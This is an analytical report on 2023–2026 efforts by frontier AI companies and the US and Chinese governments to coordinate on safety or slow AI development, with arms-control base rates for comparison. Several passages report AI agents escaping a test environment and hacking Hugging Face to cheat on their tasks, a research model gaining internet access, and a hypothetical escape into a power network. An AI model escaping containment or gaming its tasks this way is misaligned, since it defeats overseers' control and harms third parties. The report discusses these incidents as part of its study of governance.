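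The other problem is that most samples consist of cartels that the authorities caught. According to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates are that authorities uncover only 10 to 33% of cartels. Long-lived cartels have more years to get caught. Suppose that, if left alone, half of all cartels would last one year and half would last ten, and that investigators have a 10% chance of finding each one every year. They would find 10% of the short cartels and about 65% of the long ones, so long cartels would make up about 87% of the sample. But investigators also cut short the cartels they find, which lowers the recorded average. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, Harrington and Wei model how cartels form, end and are discovered to put bounds on the error.

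## AI companies: pledges, a planned standards body and a White House accord, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models of their time, began making safety promises together in 2023. On 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival companies said within nine hours of one another that AI development should slow down. By early December, six companies had agreed on audits and internal controls, and two of them had briefly held back some of their own work, but the six had not agreed on a limit to how fast any of them could develop AI. An American court might treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel, even though it would be a safety measure.

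### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. None of the leading laboratories did. That July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House to test new models before release, share information about dangers and protect their model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) from theft. Nine more companies joined later. Also in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which shares safety research but has no power over what its members build.

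*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. The average score was little more than half the available points, and 11 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they did not disclose, but outsiders could not tell.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They agreed to publish by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Most of the leading American companies published a framework by then or soon after, while several other signatories missed the deadline. Each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed one, so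 it could keep the promise without slowing down.

### Anthropic drops a pledge and asks for a brake

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in 2023, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to Quartz, the company said it was responding to a political climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

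In June Anthropic asked for a collective version of what it had given up. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They did not propose that Anthropic pause alone, because that would only change which company was ahead. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. They thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

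The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He took the American aviation regulator as a model. Qualified outsiders would have to test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that failed. The proposal would have restricted what companies sold, but not what they trained and used internally.

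In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers, who included Amodei, two of OpenAI's research chiefs and the chief scientist of Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the request, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not yet asking for one. By then, 1,224 people had signed.

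One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do so. Another signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no company was willing to stop by itself.

### The declarations of 12 September

Two events made the subject urgent. During a test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on their tasks. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

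*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at 10 a.m. in Washington on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction at 7 p.m. but said the details needed work.

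None of them named a date, a model or an amount by which to slow down. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the declarations were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect the companies from competitors.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thought a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could do catastrophic damage, and might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

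Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

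The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside some banks. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

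Anthropic committed to the first step, giving outside evaluators permanent access, whatever its rivals did. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* the day the essay was published. The evaluators had started work by the end of November. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same.

Giving an evaluator access does not guarantee that rivals learn much. METR, an independent evaluator that Amodei had named as suitable, studied Anthropic's internal data that autumn to estimate how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives METR's conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a commercial form of the transparency–security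 trade-off. A competitor deciding whether to hold back has to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

Amodei hoped the plan would gain an extra year or two for safety research, but he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead after that. He has put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Even if every American company cooperated fully, the second step could gain a year at best, and any more time would depend on the third.

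### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis had proposed in July that the United States set up a body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, the private regulator that American stockbrokers have to join. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

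Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a public–private body. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support within the administration. Li Jia, in a fuller Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before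 the government did more.

Under the plan, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting accidents and security breaches. It would also certify auditors and spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. The organisers have not explained what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, a company that left the Authority could stay in business.

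The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, which models count as "frontier", or how companies would join. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but part of the group doubted that the Center had the resources to keep up. Li reports that the group expected to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, from the first round, though a model that became capable enough could be covered later. SpaceXAI was not among the founders either, despite Musk's endorsement of the essay.

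Leaving these companies out makes agreement easier but weakens the result, because a founder that delayed a model for more testing could lose customers to a company outside the group. Some people in the industry also fear that the three founders will write standards that smaller competitors cannot meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian company outside the group, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

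The group was considering several people to lead the Authority, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Donald Trump on AI. It had not yet approached all of them.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

In mid-September, Trump called warnings about AI a hoax. On 29 September he hosted the heads of the industry at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta and Nvidia signed although their leaders had opposed new rules, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

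The companies made four commitments and set no dates. In early December they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
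| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make it possible to check whether the companies are keeping their promises, but the deadlines are easy to meet. Each company must hire an auditor by December 31, but the audit itself has no deadline, and companies write their own minimum standards. Nuclear operators accepted much stricter inspections after Three Mile Island.

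The commitments don't limit what a company may train or how quickly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still lead to something stronger, because Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

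### Could a slowdown break antitrust law?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output or hold back products. If two AI companies each agreed to delay a model by six weeks, customers could argue that the deal had deprived them of a better product. Safety is an uncertain defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they said low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, saying that was a question for Congress.

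Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the declarations, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

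The companies' natural defence against the suit is that each leader only gave an opinion and nobody agreed to anything. This is awkward for them because critics of the declarations say the same thing.

The law allows more than the companies' caution might suggest. A company may slow down by itself, announce it and hope that others follow, as long as they do not make a deal. This tacit bargaining needs no waiver. An agreement among companies to limit the pace of development probably needs legal protection. FINRA gets some protection because the government supervises it, but the planned Authority would lack that supervision. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

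### Bills in Congress

A law that applied to every company would remove the antitrust problem, and companies would not have to trust their rivals to volunteer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

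| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government direct power over the pace of development. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would feel little effect before July 2028.

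Anthropic at first lobbied for weaker rules than its chief executive's essays called for. In October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government would have had to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

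By 30 November, Amodei (2026) had proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a law based on risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a ban on training or deploying models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Government testers, or private ones licensed by the government, could stop internal training as well as releases, which goes well beyond his June proposal.

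### What the companies did after September

The companies went on releasing more capable models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was in use the same month, and Google's Gemini 4 was public by early December. These releases don't prove that the declarations were insincere, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. Decisions about new training runs are a better test, because the companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September.

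OpenAI has paused some of its AI training twice. On 18 August, before the declarations, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training has run without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

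OpenAI's September pause was a response to its own accident, though it was costly and the company used it well. On 23 September, three days into the pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. He did not make the pause conditional on anyone else stopping, and OpenAI restarted after 11 days.

Anthropic took the larger step on 30 November, when it postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic also said it was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and would not put new frontier models on general release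 until it had better filters against misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will allow the model to be used for safety work but not for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports his view that six weeks is a lot when the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would give up half of that lead.

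The 14-day wait is much weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called it so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He imagined that six more generations of Claude might lead to a dangerous level of capability once AI systems were improving themselves. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, during which the company could do other work. The legally required wait that Amodei wants would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. Amodei presumably offers less alone because competitors would not be waiting too.

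The timing also gives reason for suspicion, because the pause on releases came three weeks after Anthropic released a new model. The Soviet Union similarly announced a halt to nuclear tests in 1958 just after finishing a series of them.

No company is known to have given up a lead because its rivals agreed to do the same. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether any other company would slow down, as Anthropic wanted. The delay therefore counts as part of an attempt at coordination, although so far Anthropic has acted alone.

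### Is this real coordination?

The best evidence that the effort is real is that the companies started with verification. Evaluators working inside each company could eventually tell its rivals whether it was holding back. Anthropic let evaluators in before any rival had to, and then delayed a training run at some cost. The employees' statement suggests that many senior researchers would support a slowdown if it applied to everyone. The companies also face outside pressure to follow through. Before the November elections, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Similar threats helped win over DuPont and the nuclear operators.

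The same pressure supports a less flattering explanation, that companies promise restraint to head off laws they would like less. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown can benefit the leader by preserving its position, as the 1970 US proposal to ban tests of multiple warheads would have done for the United States. Anthropic's proposal could still be right, but companies that are behind have a reason to refuse it.

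Financial pressure also discourages restraint. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't exploit it. He expected investors to punish a slowdown, and AI shares did fall after the September declarations. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after a stock-market debut that raised $81 billion. This suggests that a short delay did not frighten investors, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

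The evidence so far suggests that the companies are coordinating on how to check safety but not on how fast to develop AI. Their pauses are consistent with an early stage of tacit bargaining, in which one company has acted and no other has responded.

| Attempt | Did the rivals agree? | Do the limits cover the leading edge? | Have they lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes, on testing, security and sharing information | No | Too early to say, with patchy evidence of compliance |
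| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, on publishing thresholds | Partly, each company sets its own | Too early to say, though several signatories missed the first deadline |
| Declarations on pacing, September 2026 | In principle, without terms | No joint limit | Too early to say |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes, six companies | No, it covers audits and controls | Too early to say, the first deadline is 31 December 2026 |
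| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Three companies plan it | Undecided | Not yet launched when its plans became public in September |

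## The United States and China on AI: talks without binding limits

Amodei's plan for slowing AI development ultimately depends on agreements with rival governments such as China's. The American and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers of AI since 2024. By early December 2026, they had agreed to keep talking and to open a channel for AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on the AI it could build.

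### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held them in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House wrote in its summary that American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China complained in its summary about American restrictions on its AI industry. No second round had taken place when Biden left office eight months later.

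Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Neither side gave up much by agreeing to the Lima statement. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China had shown no wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The situation was close to what Oye calls Harmony. The statement also did not cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response, although a false alarm from such software could lead a human to launch.

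### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the summit made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic, while the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the underlying rivalry.

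The talks took place 28 months after the round in Geneva, shortly before Xi visited Washington in late September. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents. The Americans also proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted the talks with Trump's continued public rejection of guardrails.

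Each government published its own list of results after the visit. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives the Chinese list.

| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
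| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Yes | Not listed |

Neither text explains what counts as an incident, and this gap matters more than the dispute over terminology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

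Suppose AI agents from an American company escape during a test and break into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials can see an intrusion from American servers but can't tell whether it is an accident or an attack, so a quick call from Washington might prevent retaliation. American officials would first have to hear about the escape from the company, agree that it was serious enough to report, and decide how much to reveal about what the agents could do. That last decision involves the transparency–security trade-off, because a full explanation would be more convincing but would also give a rival information about an advanced American model.

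The two governments also described the purpose of the dialogue differently. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the summit, Xi told Trump they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

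### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions AI only in reporting Xi's remarks. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the new dialogue or the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump gave no details of them.

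The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

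The broader version would forbid weapons that both countries already have, such as warship guns that can automatically detect and shoot down an incoming missile because a human might react too slowly. The narrower version would forbid very little that either military is likely to want. It would allow these guns, and perhaps also a drone that chooses its own targets during an operation that a general has approved.

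Nobody outside the meeting can tell which version Xi accepted, if he accepted either. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was stronger evidence of agreement because both governments put it in writing.

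### Competition continues during the talks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Washington has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the Biden administration combined these controls with diplomacy to reduce misunderstandings and manage risk. The Trump administration has ended up with a similar combination.

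Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. He thought this was because China was trying to build its own supply, though it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would win few concessions, but offering better chips might win more.

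On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

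Export controls restrict what a rival can obtain without limiting what a country may develop at home, so neither set of rules is a form of mutual restraint. They are better evidence of how much each government values a lead.

Officials have also said that they don't want to fall behind. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should recognise its gaps in AI and become self-reliant. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the "fairness" that Trump and Xi had agreed on in September included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).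 That is hard to reconcile with Bessent's determination to stay ahead.

Each side has also claimed that the other came to the talks from weakness. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected the United States to tighten its controls and argued that this would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. These claims may be mostly for domestic audiences. But officials who believe them will see less reason to make concessions, because they will expect their bargaining position to improve.

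### Autonomous weapons: the Geneva decision of November 2026

A larger group of governments is discussing a narrower subject, autonomous weapons, in Geneva. Once switched on, these weapons can select and attack a target without further human action. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, had discussed them for 13 years. On 21 November 2026, the members agreed to start developing rules.

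The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention's members decide by consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

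The definition could matter as much as the legal status. In a 2018 position paper, China listed five features of the weapons it considered unacceptable: lethality, no human control throughout the mission, no way to stop the weapon, indiscriminate killing, and learning that exceeded human expectations. If a weapon had to have all five, a ban would cover almost nothing, since few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop.

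Compliance would also be hard to check. A drone that needs a person's approval before it fires can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. Inspectors would have to examine the software, which might show them how to defeat the weapon.

### How far the talks have got

Rivals have often taken smaller steps before accepting a limit they could verify. The table compares US–Soviet steps on nuclear weapons with what the United States and China have done on AI.

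| Step | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication channel | Hotline agreed in June 1963 | Agreed in September 2026, with "incident" undefined |
| Statement of principle | Joint principles for disarmament talks, 1961 | Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024; military AI, described only by American officials |
| Narrow ban | Partial Test Ban, 1963 | None |
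| Verified limit | ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | None |

These steps do not have to come in order. The naval powers went straight to numerical limits in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union issued their principles in 1961, before they had a hotline. An early step also does not make a later one likely. The 1961 principles aimed at "general and complete disarmament", which never happened.

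The Soviet case also suggests that limits on AI could come too late. The hotline preceded the first verified limits on missiles by nine years. Amodei estimates that the American lead in AI is far shorter than that, so a nine-year negotiation would probably finish long after the race it was meant to restrain had changed.

### Could the talks lead to limits?

The two governments are most likely to reach a further agreement on keeping dangerous AI away from other people, which interests them both. China has proposed working together to prevent misuse, and the United States wants to hear about incidents that threaten its security. Neither government would benefit if criminals used a model to attack banks or design a disease. The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons than to limit their own, and a deal on AI misuse could begin the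 same way.

A serious accident could also change both leaders' priorities quickly. The hotline and the Partial Test Ban came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, after years of argument about inspections. Trump and Xi have frequent chances to respond. They have met three times in 2026 and are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the working groups because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

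There are stronger reasons to doubt that the talks will limit either country's own models. The American government has ruled out anything resembling global governance, and both governments are trying to get ahead. Daley's condition for a monitored US–China deal is that neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. That condition becomes harder to meet as AI does more of the work of improving AI.

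Even leaders who wanted limits would need officials able to carry them out. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that governments need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, balance economic and security interests and authorise the next steps. Without such agencies, leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". Turnover among senior American officials every four years makes this harder. The Geneva talks of 2024 fit this argument, since the two presidents had approved them but only one meeting followed.

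A channel can also fail when it is most needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had a telephone link.

An agreement on misuse by others therefore looks more likely than a limit on the most capable American and Chinese models, although a serious accident could make such a limit possible. The talks are less than three years old, the race continues, and the Geneva experts have until late 2028 to produce a text. The outcome of each attempt is still open, so the success rate excludes both.

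## How often rivals succeed: published counts and a tally of the cases

Researchers have counted arms control agreements in several ways and found success rates from zero to about 60%, depending mostly on which agreements they include. None of these counts separates attempts made under acute race pressure from the rest, but a new tally of 20 completed episodes does. Four of the 20 led to an agreement that covered the leading edge of the technology and lasted ten years. Nine of the 20 took place under acute race pressure, and two of those nine succeeded.

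### Agreements proposed since 1945

In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps listed the 48 arms control agreements that governments had proposed since 1945, with the dates each was signed and took effect. In the master's thesis *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) used Kreps's list and counted 29 agreements (60%) that entered into force.

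The list is valuable because it includes failed proposals, which most histories of treaties leave out. But it defines arms control very broadly, covering steps that build confidence or reduce the risk of accidental war as well as limits on weapons. The 29 include the Moscow–Washington hotline, two groups of countries that coordinate their nuclear export rules, a Security Council resolution, and Mongolia's nuclear-weapon-free status. Few of these restrained a weapon that rivals were racing to build. One entry also looks like a mistake, because it treats talks on a comprehensive test ban as an agreement that took effect in 1997, and no such ban has taken effect. Without that entry, the share is 28 of 48, or 58%.

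Budlong also examined how long the 29 agreements lasted, classing those that lasted more than 24 years as long. Twenty-two qualified, and the other seven had all started in 1997 or later, too recently to qualify. Two choices helped to produce this apparently almost perfect record. If a later treaty replaced an earlier one, Budlong counted the earlier one as still in force. The thesis also measured how long agreements lasted, not whether countries obeyed them. By that test the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted for more than 50 years, although the Soviet Union cheated from the start.

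Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification, and Budlong found that these tended to last. Budlong suggests that too much checking may cause disputes over technical violations. A simpler explanation, based on Downs and colleagues' idea of depth, is that an agreement that requires little of its members needs little checking and gives them little reason to leave. Budlong recorded whether each agreement had verification but not how much it required of its members, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

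### Conventional arms in Europe

Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, studied 22 agreements between rivals on non-nuclear forces, from the peace treaties that followed the First World War to the Minsk agreements of 2015 on eastern Ukraine. Each agreement got a score based mainly on how long it worked:

| Score | What happened to the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | It worked for up to 10 years |
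| 0.4 | It worked for 10 to 20 years |
| 0.6 | It worked for more than 20 years, but major rivals then suspended it or withdrew |
| 1 | It is still in effect, grew into a similar agreement, or became unnecessary because the rivalry ended |

Lippert used these thresholds as guidelines and also considered whether the parties later went to war, and why. Thirteen agreements (59%) scored 1, five (23%) scored 0.4 or 0.6, and four (18%) scored 0.

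Many of the 13 successes have little to do with arms races. Two kept soldiers off islands, Spitsbergen and Åland, and two governed the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Others were ceasefires or settlements that victors imposed on defeated countries after the Second World War. The 2008 ceasefire in Georgia receives the top score even though Russia broke several of its terms, because the fighting has not resumed.

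Five of the 22 are much closer to joint control during a race. In each of these, rival great powers agreed in peacetime to limit their own forces:

| Agreement | Years it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 13 | 0.4 |
| London naval treaties, 1930 and 1936 | 6 on average | 0 |
| Anglo-German naval agreement, 1935 | 4 | 0 |
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 32 | 0.6 |
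| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 | 15 | 0.4 |

None of the five was a full success by this standard, so the rate falls from 59% to zero without the easier agreements. But the standard is strict. The Washington treaty scores only 0.4 because it ended after 13 years, even though it lasted as long as its signatories had promised.

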